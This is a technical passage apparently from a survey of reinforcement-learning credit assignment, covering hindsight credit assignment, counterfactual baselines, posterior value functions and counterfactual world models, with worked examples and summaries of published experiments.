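Comparing actions becomes even harder when the learner incurs a penalty each time it switches actions. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues note that these switching costs leave the $\sqrt T$ regret rate intact under full feedback but raise the bandit rate to $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. A bandit learner can compare two actions only by switching between them, so it incurs the penalty when it gathers this information.

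### Critics that score every action

It may seem that an actor-critic agent already has a way out. The critic can estimate $Q(s,a)$ for any action, so the agent can update its policy for all of them at once:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\sum_a Q(s_t,a)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a|s_t)\Big]$$

*Mean Actor Critic* (2017) uses this all-action gradient, which often includes actions the agent never executed. *Expected Policy Gradients for Reinforcement Learning* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2018) extends the idea to continuous actions by replacing the sum with an integral, and proves that this approach reduces the variance of the gradient.

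The all-action gradient removes the variance that comes from which action the policy happened to pick. This variance matters very little in the running example. Given a perfect critic, an even policy and no baseline, an agent that uses only the action it picked needs 36 episodes to get the sign of the gradient right at two standard errors. The other 24,000 or so episodes go into learning what the actions are worth, which the all-action gradient doesn't help with. The critic still estimates B's value from episodes with B. If those make up 1% of the data, the agent updates its policy for B in every episode, but with an estimate based on hardly any evidence. A critic that bootstraps can pool data about M, but it still needs episodes with B to learn how often B leads to M.

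*All-Action Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) analyses the case where the critic is approximate. Including more actions in the sum removes most of the variance but can't make the critic more accurate. *Mean Actor Critic* also warns that increased bias may make the method perform worse than the ordinary one.

### Reasoning from outcomes to actions

Harutyunyan and colleagues, then at DeepMind, wanted each episode to update every relevant action without relying on such a critic. Besides the three obstacles, their 2019 paper lists a fourth issue with existing methods, the use of time as a proxy for relevance. TD($\lambda$) gives an action less credit for a reward the longer ago the agent took it. With $\lambda=0.9$, an action 50 steps before the reward gets about 0.5% of the adjustment that the latest action gets. This is too little if the early action was picking up the key and the later ones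 were walking down a corridor. Discounting also reduces credit as the delay grows, and *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) still classes temporal-difference learning among the methods that assign credit by distance in time.

A value function predicts what will follow an action. "Hindsight Credit Assignment" proposes reversing this prediction by starting from what followed and estimating which action the agent probably took.

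"Hindsight Credit Assignment" motivates its method by analogy with rare-event simulation, where importance sampling gives accurate estimates from few episodes. An agent that has just experienced a rare and significant outcome should likewise be able to learn a lot from it quickly. The analogy is limited because a modified simulator produces more rare events, whereas this method only changes how the agent interprets episodes that have already happened. In the running example, the agent still waits about 670 episodes for its first reward, so any gain has to come from learning more from that reward once it arrives.

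Let $F$ be something that the agent observes later, such as a state or the return. The hindsight distribution is the probability that the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, given that $F$ followed:

$$h(a|s,F)=P(a_0=a\mid s_0=s,\ F)$$

The probability of taking $a$ and then seeing $F$ is $\pi(a|s)\,P(F|s,a)$. It is also $P(F|s)\,h(a|s,F)$. Setting the two equal, which is Bayes' rule, gives

$$\frac{h(a|s,F)}{\pi(a|s)}=\frac{P(F|s,a)}{P(F|s)}$$

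The right-hand side is the probability of the outcome after $a$ divided by its probability under the policy as a whole. The ratio is 1 if the action makes no difference to the outcome, above 1 if it makes the outcome more likely, and below 1 if it makes the outcome less likely. The time between the action and the outcome does not enter the ratio unless the designer includes it.

### The state-conditional formula

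The action value is the immediate reward plus the later rewards, weighted by the chance of reaching the states that give them. Let $r(s,a)$ be the expected immediate reward and $r^\pi(y)$ the average reward that the policy gets in state $y$. Then

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\sum_{k\ge1}\gamma^k\sum_y P(s_k=y|s,a)\,r^\pi(y)$$

This step uses the Markov property, since it assumes that once the agent is in $y$, the reward no longer depends on $a$. By Bayes' rule, we can replace $P(s_k=y|s,a)$ with $P(s_k=y|s)$ times the hindsight ratio:

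$$Q^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k\ge1}\gamma^k\,\frac{h_k(a|s,s_k)}{\pi(a|s)}\,r_k\Big]$$

The average now runs over all episodes from $s$, whichever action they started with. An episode that started with A therefore contributes to the value of B, to the extent that B leads to the same states. The immediate reward is left out of this average because it depends on the action itself. The agent still has to learn it from the actions it took, so the original problem remains for immediate rewards.

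Subtracting $V^\pi(s)$ changes the weight on each later reward to the ratio minus 1. Rewards in states that the action doesn't influence then have zero weight in the advantage, which can remove a lot of noise.

The distribution $h_k$ is harder to learn because it depends on the agent reaching the state $y$ after exactly $k$ steps. Harutyunyan and colleagues prove that the formula still holds if we replace $h_k$ with $h$, the probability of $a$ given that the agent reached $y$ after a random number of steps drawn from a geometric distribution with parameter $\gamma$.

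### The return-conditional formula

The agent can also condition on the return $G$. The same substitution gives

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[G\,\frac{h(a|s,G)}{\pi(a|s)}\Big]$$

This version needs no Markov property, since it never mentions an intermediate state. Applying Bayes' rule in the other direction expresses the value of the state through episodes that start with $a$, and subtracting it from $Q$ gives an advantage:

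$$\mathrm{Adv}^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(1-\frac{\pi(a|s)}{h(a|s,G)}\Big)G\ \Big|\ s,a\Big]$$

The term $G\,\pi/h$ works as a baseline. A baseline that depends on the action and the return normally biases the policy gradient, but this one averages to $V^\pi(s)$ for every action, so its expected contribution to the gradient is zero. An agent that uses it doesn't need a value function, but it gives up the all-action update and updates the policy only through the action it took.

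The formula also requires that every return the policy can get is possible after every action. *Would I have gotten that reward?* (Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple case where this fails. One action always gives 1 and the other always gives −2, and the policy picks them with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The average return is zero, so the advantages are 1 and −2. But each return identifies the action that produced it, so the exact hindsight probability $h$ is 1 for whichever action the agent took, and the formula wrongly gives 1/3 and −4/3.

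### One reward, two updates

In the running example, either action can lead to a reward or no reward, so the condition holds. If the policy chooses both actions equally often, an episode succeeds with probability 0.0015. Given a success, the probability that the agent took B is 0.5 × 0.002 / 0.0015 = 2/3.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the policy | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability given a reward | 1/3 | 2/3 |
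| Hindsight ratio | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Ratio × 0.0015 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

The last row contains the correct action values. An agent that knows the ratios can use each reward to update both estimates, counting it as 4/3 for B and 2/3 for A no matter which action came before it. Even if the first reward follows A, this agent moves towards B, whereas a Monte Carlo learner prefers A.

The effect is larger when the agent rarely picks B. If it picks B 1% of the time, 98% of its rewards follow A, but all of those rewards still count in favour of B because B's ratio is 1.98 and A's is 0.99.

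These ratios are averages over all successful episodes, so they don't show what B would have led to in a particular episode with the same luck. Work from 2020 onwards addresses that question.

### What the agent gets by counting

The agent doesn't know the ratios, so it has to learn them from the same episodes. Suppose it does this in the most direct way, by counting. Out of $N$ episodes, $S$ succeed, and $S_a$ of those started with action $a$. The estimated hindsight probability is $S_a/S$, and the estimated action value is

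$$\hat Q(a)=\frac{S}{N}\cdot\frac{S_a/S}{\pi(a)}=\frac{S_a}{N\,\pi(a)}$$

The total number of successes cancels, leaving exactly the importance-weighted Monte Carlo estimate, in which a reward after $a$ is weighted by $1/\pi(a)$ and a reward after any other action by zero. If the agent divides by the observed share of episodes with $a$ instead of by $\pi(a)$, it gets the plain average return after $a$. Similarly, putting the counted ratios into the all-action policy gradient formula gives the ordinary update without a baseline.

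So for a single decision with a 0-or-1 outcome, an agent that counts in hindsight needs as many episodes as before. If the first reward follows A, the estimated ratios are 2 for A and 0 for B, and the agent moves towards A like any other learner. It needs about 36 rewards, or 24,000 episodes, to establish that more than half of all successes follow B. If it chooses B only 1% of the time, it has to learn that B accounts for 2% of successes instead of 1%, which takes about 800 rewards, or 800,000 episodes.

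*TreeHCA* (Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues, 2026) gives the identity behind this. For 0-or-1 rewards, the hindsight ratio given success equals $Q^\pi(s,a)/V^\pi(s)$. Learning the ratio is therefore the same as learning how good an action is compared with the policy's average.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that for one decision followed by one reward, a gradient with exact ratios never has more variance than the plain policy gradient. In this example, though, an agent that knows B's exact ratio is 4/3 can rank the actions before it has seen any reward. Hindsight can reduce the number of episodes needed only if the learned model is better than a table of counts, either by exploiting the structure of the task or by generalising.

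### Where a saving can come from

Intermediate states are one kind of structure. If the agent can see M, it can learn the ratio there from every visit, with or without a reward. After 670 episodes it has visited M about 100 times, about 67 of them after B, so B's ratio is already close to 4/3 when the first reward arrives. The agent then credits B more than A even if the reward followed A. Bootstrapping does this too. If the agent estimates probabilities from counts and divides by the observed share of each action, the state-conditional estimate is identical to the bootstrapped one, so the benefit is the same. If M is hidden and the reward arrives while the agent sees only O, the ratio at O is 1 and both actions get 0.0015, which is the same aliasing bias that bootstrapping has.

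Hindsight does beat the older methods in a task that combines hidden state with noise. Suppose M is hidden, the irrelevant rewards arrive while the agent sees O, and successful episodes end on a screen that no other episode reaches. Every episode passes through O, so the counted ratio there is exactly 1 for both actions, and the irrelevant rewards cancel when the two are compared. At the success screen, B's ratio tends to 4/3. Hindsight needs 24,000 episodes to rank the actions, Monte Carlo needs 16 million, and one-step bootstrapping never learns the difference.

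This depends on O containing no trace of the action, which is the same aliasing that makes bootstrapping fail. If the agent's observation recorded its choice, the hindsight probability of that choice would be 1, the irrelevant rewards would count in full, and the agent would again need 16 million episodes.

The other hope is generalisation. Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that hindsight distributions should be easier to learn than the alternatives. A model of the environment that predicts the future has to represent the full distribution over states, which has long been difficult when states are complex. A hindsight model only has to identify one action from a usually short list. Often only a few actions can explain a given future, even though each action can lead to many futures. Learning $h$ is also an ordinary classification problem, with the action as the label, so efficient supervised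 learning methods apply.

This is a good argument for preferring hindsight models to models of the environment, but a much weaker one for preferring them to value functions, which also don't have to predict states and which generalise between similar situations. The argument also doesn't address rarity. Under an even policy, 10,000 episodes contain about 15 examples of what the agent did before a reward, and a classifier has to learn from those. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge this scarcity for hindsight models that condition on rewards.

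Language models still have this problem. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) notes that estimating a token's hindsight probability precisely would take either extra attempts from the same point in the text or an additional model. Mukherjee and colleagues avoid this by using outside information, in the form of a reference answer. They approximate the ratio by how much a step raises the model's own probability of that answer, so the agent gets a signal even from failed attempts.

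### The shortcut experiment

"Hindsight Credit Assignment" (2019) compares the two methods with a standard actor-critic method on three small tasks, with 100 runs each. The agent learns the hindsight distribution at the same time as the policy. The tasks have noise, aliasing and neglected actions, but none has a rare reward, so they don't test the case that motivated the analogy with rare-event simulation.

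In the shortcut task, the agent moves along a chain of states towards a goal. In each state, one action jumps straight to the goal, and the other moves one state along but has a 10% chance of jumping to the goal instead. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. With a chain of five states, the state-conditional method learned to take the shortcut faster than the baseline.

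Harutyunyan and colleagues also fixed the policy and estimated the advantage of the shortcut from 1,000 episodes. The less often the policy took the shortcut, the harder it was to estimate its advantage from the few episodes in which it was taken, while the hindsight estimates stayed closer to the truth. This is the most direct test of the third obstacle. The hindsight method works here because the states along the chain show which action the agent took. An agent that reaches the second state cannot have taken the shortcut in the first, so the step penalties from there on count only against the slow action. The agent therefore learns that the shortcut avoids these penalties without having to take the shortcut.

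### The delayed-effect experiment

Only the first action matters here. It determines whether the agent ends in a state that gives a reward of 1 or −1, and everything in between looks the same either way.

When the middle rewards were noisy (standard deviation 2) and the methods used full returns, the baseline overcame the aliasing, but the noise hurt its performance. The state-conditional method was the most robust as the noise increased because the middle states have a ratio of 1. The return-conditional method did no better than the baseline because it has to infer the action from a total that includes all the noise, which is as hard as learning the values directly.

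Another version had no noise, but the agent bootstrapped after three steps, while still among the look-alike states. The baseline failed, as expected, but the state-conditional method succeeded. In theory it should have failed too, because with an exact hindsight distribution, the ratio at a look-alike state is 1 and the agent learns nothing about its first action.

Harutyunyan and colleagues explain this in an appendix. The learned distribution is inexact, and it changes faster than the policy. If the policy currently gives the bad action the higher probability, the look-alike states have a negative value. Because the bad action appears often in its training data, the hindsight model assigns that action an even higher probability than the policy does. The ratio is then above 1, and multiplying it by a negative value pushes the bad action down. The effect persisted across learning rates and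 starting points, but it is a side effect of imperfect learning that the theory does not predict.

The theorem behind the bootstrapped version is also flawed. Meulemans and colleagues found that its proof assumes two quantities are independent when they are not. Their corrected version uses a separate ratio for the state where the agent bootstraps, conditioned on reaching that state in exactly the number of steps the agent took.

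### The ambiguous-bandit experiment

The last task has a single decision and no delay. Each of two actions usually leads to its own state but sometimes leads to the other action's state. The states give rewards with means of 1 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so a single reward is weak evidence about which action is better.

Both hindsight methods learned faster than the baseline when the agent could observe the state. When the state was hidden, the state-conditional method had nothing informative to condition on and lost its advantage, but the return-conditional method still improved on the baseline.

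That last result is consistent with the counting argument because rewards here can take any value. The return-conditional method sorted returns into ten bins. With counted probabilities, this amounts to Monte Carlo with each return replaced by the average of its bin. That average includes data from both actions, which removes some noise. With 0-or-1 rewards, all returns in a bin are identical, so averaging changes nothing. This only partly explains the gain, because the actual algorithm learned its probabilities gradually. The results also depended on the number of bins.

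### An independent reproduction

*Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022), a thesis, repeated two of the experiments with 1,000 runs each and compared the state-conditional method with a plain policy gradient. It did not reproduce the original result on the shortcut task. The plain policy gradient was consistently a little better, and it remained better in every variant. Adding 20 slow actions to each state should have favoured the state-conditional method, which updates all actions at once, but it increased the policy gradient's lead. The thesis suggests that the hindsight model had to learn probabilities for many more actions, and that its early errors slowed the policy's learning.

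The comparison isn't exact because the baselines differ, and so did the average return before any learning. The published code also departs from the paper. Instead of estimating the immediate reward separately, it multiplies the observed reward by a ratio that should be close to 1. The thesis follows the code because this worked at least as well as the alternatives in its tests.

The gain on the delayed-effect task held up, and it grew as the task got harder. With 20 states and 20 bad actions, the plain policy gradient learned faster without noise. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.3, the hindsight method was ahead, and at 0.5 the plain policy gradient could no longer solve the task in the episodes available. On a small version of the video game Pong, the hindsight method learned slightly faster at first and then fell behind.

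To locate the problem, the thesis replaced the learned hindsight distribution $h$ with the exact one. The agent then beat both the learned version and the plain policy gradient on both of the original tasks, so the main weakness is in learning $h$. The gain was clearer on the delayed-effect task. On the shortcut task, learning became almost instant only when $h$ gave all the credit for reaching the goal to the action that gets there directly. This counts slightly against the objection to time as a proxy, since the agent did best when speed mattered.

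Exact distributions are available only in toy problems, so the thesis also tested training the hindsight model on extra episodes. Using two new episodes per policy update greatly improved results on the original tasks but required more data. Replaying old episodes barely helped on the shortcut task and worsened results on the others, probably because the hindsight distribution depends on the policy and old episodes come from a policy the agent no longer uses. Learning these probabilities efficiently from limited data was already one of the open questions in *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which began the work on fixing the method.

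## Separating an action's effect from luck (from 2020)

Suppose the agent in the running example takes A and gets no reward. The interventional question is what would happen if it took B, averaged over everything that chance might bring. The counterfactual question is what would have happened if it had taken B in that same episode, with the same luck. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021; first posted in 2020) points out that action values answer only the interventional question. The same is true of hindsight ratios, which average over all episodes with a given outcome.

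To write the difference down, let $u$ stand for everything apart from the action that affects the rest of the episode, including the agent's own later choices. The return is then a fixed function of the state, the action and this luck, $G=f(s,a,u)$. Such a description of an environment is a structural causal model. If the agent took action $a$ and then observed the events $\tau$, the two quantities for another action $b$ are

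$$Q(s,b)=\mathbb{E}_u\big[f(s,b,u)\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_u\big[f(s,b,u)\mid s,a,\tau\big]$$

The action value averages over all possible luck, while the counterfactual return averages only over luck that could have produced the observed episode.

This matters most when the return is noisy. In the variant with irrelevant rewards, suppose these rewards average zero but add up to 1.3 in an episode that starts with A. A looks excellent compared with the average return, but choosing B in the same episode would have earned just as much, because the 1.3 would have come either way.

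### Replaying an episode in a model

Buesing, Weber and colleagues computed counterfactual returns in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (2018). Their method infers which random events could have produced a recorded episode, then works out how the episode would have gone if the agent had acted differently under the same random events. The agent uses these replayed episodes to evaluate and improve its policy.

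Unlike ordinary simulation, replaying a real episode doesn't require knowing how often each kind of luck occurs, because the luck comes from what really happened. But someone has to supply the function $f$. Mesnard and colleagues wanted a method that works without a model, since complex and partly hidden environments are hard to model.

### Adding luck to the baseline

A football match illustrates the idea. Alice has just moved to a new city and plays with children she has never met. She makes mistakes, but her teammate Megan turns out to be very good and scores the winning goal. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a policy gradient makes everything Alice did more likely, including her mistakes. An ordinary baseline doesn't help, because before the match Alice could only assume that Megan was average and that their chance of winning was 50%.

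After the match, Alice knows how good Megan is. With Megan playing, their team was likely to win whatever Alice did, so the baseline should have been close to 1 and the advantage of Alice's actions close to 0. Alice can take Megan's skill into account in the baseline because her own play didn't affect how good Megan is.

Let $\Phi_t$ be a summary of what the agent learns later in the episode, and let $V(s_t,\Phi_t)$ be the expected return given both the state and this summary. Mesnard and colleagues first give a policy gradient that works for almost any summary:

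$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\Big(G_t-\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{P(a_t|s_t,\Phi_t)}\,V(s_t,\Phi_t)\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big]$$

The fraction is the inverse of the hindsight ratio that Harutyunyan and colleagues use, and it can add a lot of variance. It equals 1 if the summary contains no information about the action. The gradient then has the usual form with a better-informed baseline:

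$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\big(G_t-V(s_t,\Phi_t)\big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big]$$

It is unbiased for the same reason as before. Given the state and the summary, the action still has probability $\pi(a|s)$, so the baseline multiplies a sum of gradients that equals zero.

The variance of the advantage estimate cannot rise. Since $V(s_t,\Phi_t)$ is the average return given the summary,

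$$\mathbb{E}\big[(G_t-V(s_t,\Phi_t))^2\big]=\mathbb{E}[G_t^2]-\mathbb{E}[V(s_t,\Phi_t)^2]$$

and the same identity holds for the ordinary baseline $V(s_t)$. The ordinary value is the average of $V(s_t,\Phi_t)$ over all summaries, and the square of an average is never more than the average of the squares. The informed baseline therefore subtracts at least as much. (The published proof prints this last inequality the wrong way round, but the result is correct.) The guarantee covers the advantage estimate, which largely drives the variance of the gradient but does not fully determine it.

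In the running example, the total of the irrelevant rewards is a valid summary because it does not depend on the choice between A and B. Subtracting it reduces the number of episodes needed to learn which action is better from 16 million to 24,000, the same number as without those rewards.

### When the summary reveals the action

A baseline that contains too much hindsight removes the signal along with the noise. If the summary contains the whole return, the baseline equals the return and every advantage estimate is zero. *Hindsight Value Function for Variance Reduction in Stochastic Dynamic Environment* (2021) derives this result and likewise requires hindsight information that is unrelated to the agent's actions. *Value-driven Hindsight Modelling* (2020) avoids the problem by not using a hindsight value as a baseline. It uses one during training to learn which features of the future matter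 for the return, then has the agent predict those features from the current state.

The mistake is less obvious if the summary in the running example records whether the agent reached M, which seems like harmless information. Reaching M is the only way the choice affects the reward, so once the baseline accounts for M, only the luck of M's payout remains, and that is the same after A and after B. The expected gradient is therefore exactly zero. The agent treats B's whole advantage as good luck, which Mesnard and colleagues compare to learned helplessness.

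Whether M would have paid is a permitted kind of luck, but the agent finds out only by going to M, so having this information is itself evidence of which action it took. If a light showed in every episode whether M would pay, the agent could safely include the light in its baseline. This would only reduce the number of episodes it needs from 24,000 to about 20,400, because M would still pay nothing in 99% of them.

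### Learning what counts as luck

In most tasks nobody can say in advance which later events the agent's action did not affect. Mesnard and colleagues train a neural network to work this out. It computes a summary from the whole episode, and training pushes it in two directions. The summary should help predict the return, and it should not help a second network guess which action the agent took. The penalty for revealing the action is the divergence between the policy and the second network's guess:

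$$\sum_a \pi(a|s_t)\,\log\frac{\pi(a|s_t)}{h(a|s_t,\Phi_t)}$$

This penalty is zero when the guess $h$ is no better than the policy's own probabilities. The gradient is therefore guaranteed to be unbiased only if the network that produces $h$ guesses well. If the network misses information in the summary about the action, the penalty is too low and the baseline is biased.

In the first experiment, the agent saw a number between −10 and 10 and had to choose the same number. Its reward was minus the squared error, plus noise, and it then received a feedback vector that mixed the number, its choice and the noise. As the noise grew, an ordinary policy gradient got much worse, while the new method was largely unaffected. At very low noise, the new method did worse than the ordinary one because its summary still contained traces of the action, so it attributed part of the reward to chance when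 chance had almost no role. Weakening the penalty made performance much worse.

In the second experiment, which extends the key-and-door task, the agent passes through a room with ten apples between the key and the door. Each apple is worth 1 in some episodes and 10 in others, so an agent that picks them all gets 10 or 100. Opening the door is worth 1. The ordinary baseline for the apples is 55, which gives the following advantage estimates for an agent that always picks every apple.

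| | Apples worth 10 | Apples worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline, with key and door | 46 | −44 |
| Ordinary baseline, without | 45 | −45 |
| Baseline that includes the apples' value, with key and door | 1 | 1 |
| Baseline that includes the apples' value, without | 0 | 0 |

Across ten runs, a standard actor-critic method needed about 3 billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door, while the new method learned the task quickly and consistently. Its network had learned to focus mainly on the moments just after the agent picked up an apple, and little on the door. When every apple was worth 1, both the actor-critic method and the new method solved the task perfectly. Both of Harutyunyan and colleagues' methods struggled even then, probably because they depend more on the accuracy of their hindsight probabilities.

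In the third experiment, each episode mixed steps from up to six unrelated tasks, with rewards between 2 and 100. The new method solved all of them within 500 million steps. After 2 billion steps, the actor-critic method had reliably solved only the two with the largest rewards, 80 and 100.

All three experiments test noise. None has a rare reward like the running example's, because an agent that does the right thing gets its reward every time or nearly every time.

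### Posterior value functions

Megan's skill was part of the state of the match from the start, but Alice couldn't see it. *Posterior Value Functions* (Nota, Thomas and Da Silva, 2021) uses hindsight to account for this kind of luck. The agent learns more from later observations about the hidden state it was in when it acted. The baseline is the average value of the possible hidden states, weighted by how likely each now appears.

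At first sight this should be biased. The inference depends on the action, since a win after poor play by Alice says more about Megan than a win after good play. But the bias cancels on average. Let $o$ be what the agent had observed when it acted, $s$ the hidden state, and $y$ everything that it observed afterwards. For any action $a$,

$$\mathbb{E}_y\Big[\sum_s P(s|o,a,y)\,V(o,s)\;\Big|\;o,a\Big]=\sum_s P(s|o)\,V(o,s)=V(o)$$

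Some outcomes raise Alice's opinion of Megan and others lower it. Her opinion stays the same on average over all the outcomes that can follow a given action, because Alice's action cannot change how good Megan already was. The baseline therefore has the same expected value for every action, which is enough to make the gradient unbiased.

Nota and colleagues prove that these baselines never give the policy gradient a higher variance than traditional baselines do. The proof requires an accurate model of how hidden states lead to observations, so the method replaces Mesnard and colleagues' penalty with the problem of building that model. The method also doesn't help in the running example with hidden M, because the agent knows exactly where it is when it chooses, and the hidden state arises only as a result of that choice.

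Sometimes the environment reveals the hidden states afterward, so the agent doesn't have to infer them. *Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability* (2023) shows that this removes much of the difficulty. When the number of states is finite, the amount of data its algorithm needs does not depend on how informative the observations were at the time.

### Editing an episode instead of imagining one

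The most recent work returns to world models, which are neural networks that predict the next state from the current state and action. An agent can use them to try out actions without taking them. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a counterfactual world model, which also takes an observed transition as input. Given that the agent was in state $\hat s$, took action $\hat a$ and ended up in $\hat s'$, the model predicts where the agent would have ended up if it had taken action $a$ with the same luck. Kim and colleagues compare an ordinary world model to an image generator and a counterfactual one to an image editor.

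Working out how a different action would have changed an observed outcome can be much easier than predicting an outcome in advance. For example, someone caught in yesterday's rain can say whether an umbrella would have kept them dry, even though predicting next week's weather is hard. A counterfactual world model can copy the luck from the observation and only has to learn what the action changes, whereas an ordinary world model also has to learn how often each kind of luck occurs.

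Kim and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Suppose the counterfactual model learns from $N$ pairs of transitions that have the same luck but independently chosen actions, and that a finite set $\Omega$ of candidate models includes the correct one. On a scale from 0 to 1, its expected error is at most

$$\frac{1+\log|\Omega|}{N}$$

however complicated the luck is. An ordinary world model trained on the same $2N$ transitions has a larger worst-case error if luck can take enough different values, or if luck affects the next state much more than the action does. These are sufficient conditions for worst cases, so they show when editing is easier but not how much easier it is in a typical task.

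Pairs with the same luck usually come from a simulator that can repeat its random numbers. For environments without such a simulator, Kim and colleagues use a diffusion model, which generates an image by gradually removing noise from a random starting pattern. They run the process backwards to find the pattern that would have produced the observed frame, then run it forwards from that pattern with a different action.

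The agent uses the edited episodes in a policy gradient, with a group baseline similar to the one in GRPO. Each group contains one real episode and $m-1$ counterfactual versions of it, all starting from the same state. The baseline for each is the mean return of the others:

$$\hat g=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\Big(G_j-\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{l\neq j}G_l\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_j|s)$$

The episodes in a group all have the same luck, so whatever luck adds to every return cancels out. If each episode had separate luck, the method would be the standard one called leave-one-out.

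### When sharing luck helps

Sharing luck lowers the variance only if luck mostly affects all actions alike. Let $\sigma_{\text{luck}}$ be the standard deviation, across different luck, of the policy's average return. Let $\sigma_{\text{inter}}$ measure how much luck changes the differences between actions. Kim and colleagues prove that sharing luck gives a lower variance than separate luck whenever

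$$\sigma_{\text{luck}}\ge\big(1+\sqrt{m+4}\big)\,\sigma_{\text{inter}}$$

With groups of four, $\sigma_{\text{luck}}$ has to be at least 3.8 times $\sigma_{\text{inter}}$. The running example with irrelevant rewards easily meets this condition, since $\sigma_{\text{luck}}$ is about 1 and $\sigma_{\text{inter}}$ is below 0.03.

They also built a task in which sharing should do harm. In each episode, a coin flip decides which of two actions is better. A group of four contains four coin flips with separate luck but only one with shared luck, so the whole group can point in the wrong direction. The variance was 3.45 times as high with shared luck. When they added luck that affected both actions equally, the disadvantage of sharing shrank and then reversed at the point the theory for this task predicted.

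### Results with counterfactual world models

The first test was a version of Mesnard and colleagues' number-matching task. With almost no noise, shared and separate luck gave the same gradient variance. At the highest noise level, shared luck cut the variance 45-fold, from about 268,000 to 6,000, and a learned counterfactual model did equally well. The counterfactual model's bias was 0.3% of the size of the true gradient. The bias was 1.8 times the size of the gradient with an ordinary learned world model, and 8.7 times with Kim and colleagues' own implementation of Mesnard and colleagues' method. The last result illustrates how important it is to keep the action out of the summary.

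Another test used Chrome's dinosaur game, modified so that some obstacles require jumping, some ducking and some standing still. Each method had 15 training runs.

| Method | Obstacles hit |
|---|---|
| Separate luck, simulator | 7.3% |
| Shared luck, simulator | 3.3% |
| Separate luck, learned world model | 7.9% |
| Shared luck, learned counterfactual model | 3.8% |
| PPO | 3.3% |

These averages make the new method look somewhat better than it is. With separate luck, the results had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points across runs, so a few failed runs probably account for much of the gap. PPO did as well as the best version of the new method, although its results varied more. The learned counterfactual model also took 75 minutes per 100 updates, compared with 7 for the simulator.

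A direct check in the dinosaur game showed that the inferred luck contained information about the action. From the starting pattern, a classifier could tell 98% of the time which of the three actions the agent had actually taken. But this information did not seem to reach the edited frames, since a classifier did no better with them than with the frame before the action. The remaining bias was small compared with the noise in a single batch.

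On a simplified version of the interleaved tasks, the agent with a learned counterfactual model made the right choice 99.99% of the time after about a million steps. Leave-one-out reached 93.6% with an ordinary world model and 82.0% with real episodes. On a simplified key-and-door task, the new method and PPO both reached about 98%.

The theory assumes that luck is independent from one step to the next. A persistent hidden state, such as a teammate's skill, violates this assumption, and Kim and colleagues leave that case for future work.

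### What shared luck saves in the running example

We can now compare A and B in pairs of episodes, one for each action, and ask how many pairs it takes to rank them at two standard errors. The variance of the difference in return is

$$\mathrm{Var}(G_B-G_A)=\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(G_A,G_B)$$

When the two episodes in a pair have separate luck, the covariance is zero and the irrelevant rewards raise the number of pairs needed to 8 million. Giving both episodes the same irrelevant rewards makes these cancel, which reduces the number to 12,000.

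The remaining luck decides whether the agent reaches M and whether M pays. Suppose a random number between 0 and 1 decides who reaches M. A gets there if the number is below 0.1, and B gets there if it is below 0.2. A second number decides whether M pays, and it is also the same for both. B then succeeds whenever A does, and the two returns differ only in the one episode in 1,000 where B succeeds alone. This is the best possible case, and it takes

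$$n=\frac{4\times 0.000999}{0.001^2}\approx 4{,}000\ \text{pairs}$$

If B instead reaches M when the number is above 0.8, it still gets there 20% of the time, but never when A does. The returns then differ in three episodes out of 1,000, and the agent again needs 12,000 pairs.

| Luck within each pair | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| All separate | 8 million |
| Same irrelevant rewards, the rest separate | 12,000 |
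| Same irrelevant rewards, B succeeds whenever A does | 4,000 |
| Same irrelevant rewards, A and B never succeed together | 12,000 |

Knowing the counterfactual outcomes removes the noise, but the agent still needs at least a third as many pairs as it would without them. If A and B succeed at small rates $p$ and $2p$, the number of pairs falls from $12/p$ to $4/p$ at best, so it still grows in proportion as success becomes rarer. When $p = 0.001$, $4/p$ is 4,000 pairs, and the agent's decision depends on about four episodes in which B would have succeeded and A would not.

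These counts also assume that the counterfactual model is given. A model that correctly predicts that B succeeds whenever A does already implies that B is at least as good as A, and learning that relationship from experience would require data about rare successes.

### Why the gradient survives the wrong counterfactuals

The agent cannot learn from any record of ordinary episodes which version of the random number is right. Each episode shows what followed one action, and the success rates are 0.001 and 0.002 in both versions. The versions differ only in what would have happened in the same episode with the other action, which nobody ever observes.

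Mesnard and colleagues discuss a medical example with the same ambiguity. Two thirds of patients recover with a drug and one third without it. The patients belong to three equally common genetic types, which doctors can't distinguish. Two possible explanations fit the trial data. In one, the first type always recovers, the second recovers only with the drug, and the third never recovers, so the drug never hurts anyone. In the other, the first two types recover only with the drug and the third recovers only without it, so the drug prevents a third of patients from recovering.

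Someone who wants to know whether the drug harmed a particular patient needs the right explanation. Someone who only has to decide whether to prescribe it does not, because the average of a difference is the difference of the averages, however the individual cases pair up:

$$\mathbb{E}[G_B-G_A]=\mathbb{E}[G_B]-\mathbb{E}[G_A]$$

Both explanations give an average benefit of one third, but the estimates for individual patients vary more with the second. Each patient's estimated benefit is 0 or 1/2 with the first explanation, for a variance of 1/18, and −1 or 1 with the second, for a variance of 8/9. A doctor who relied on the second explanation would therefore need more patients to reach the same conclusion.

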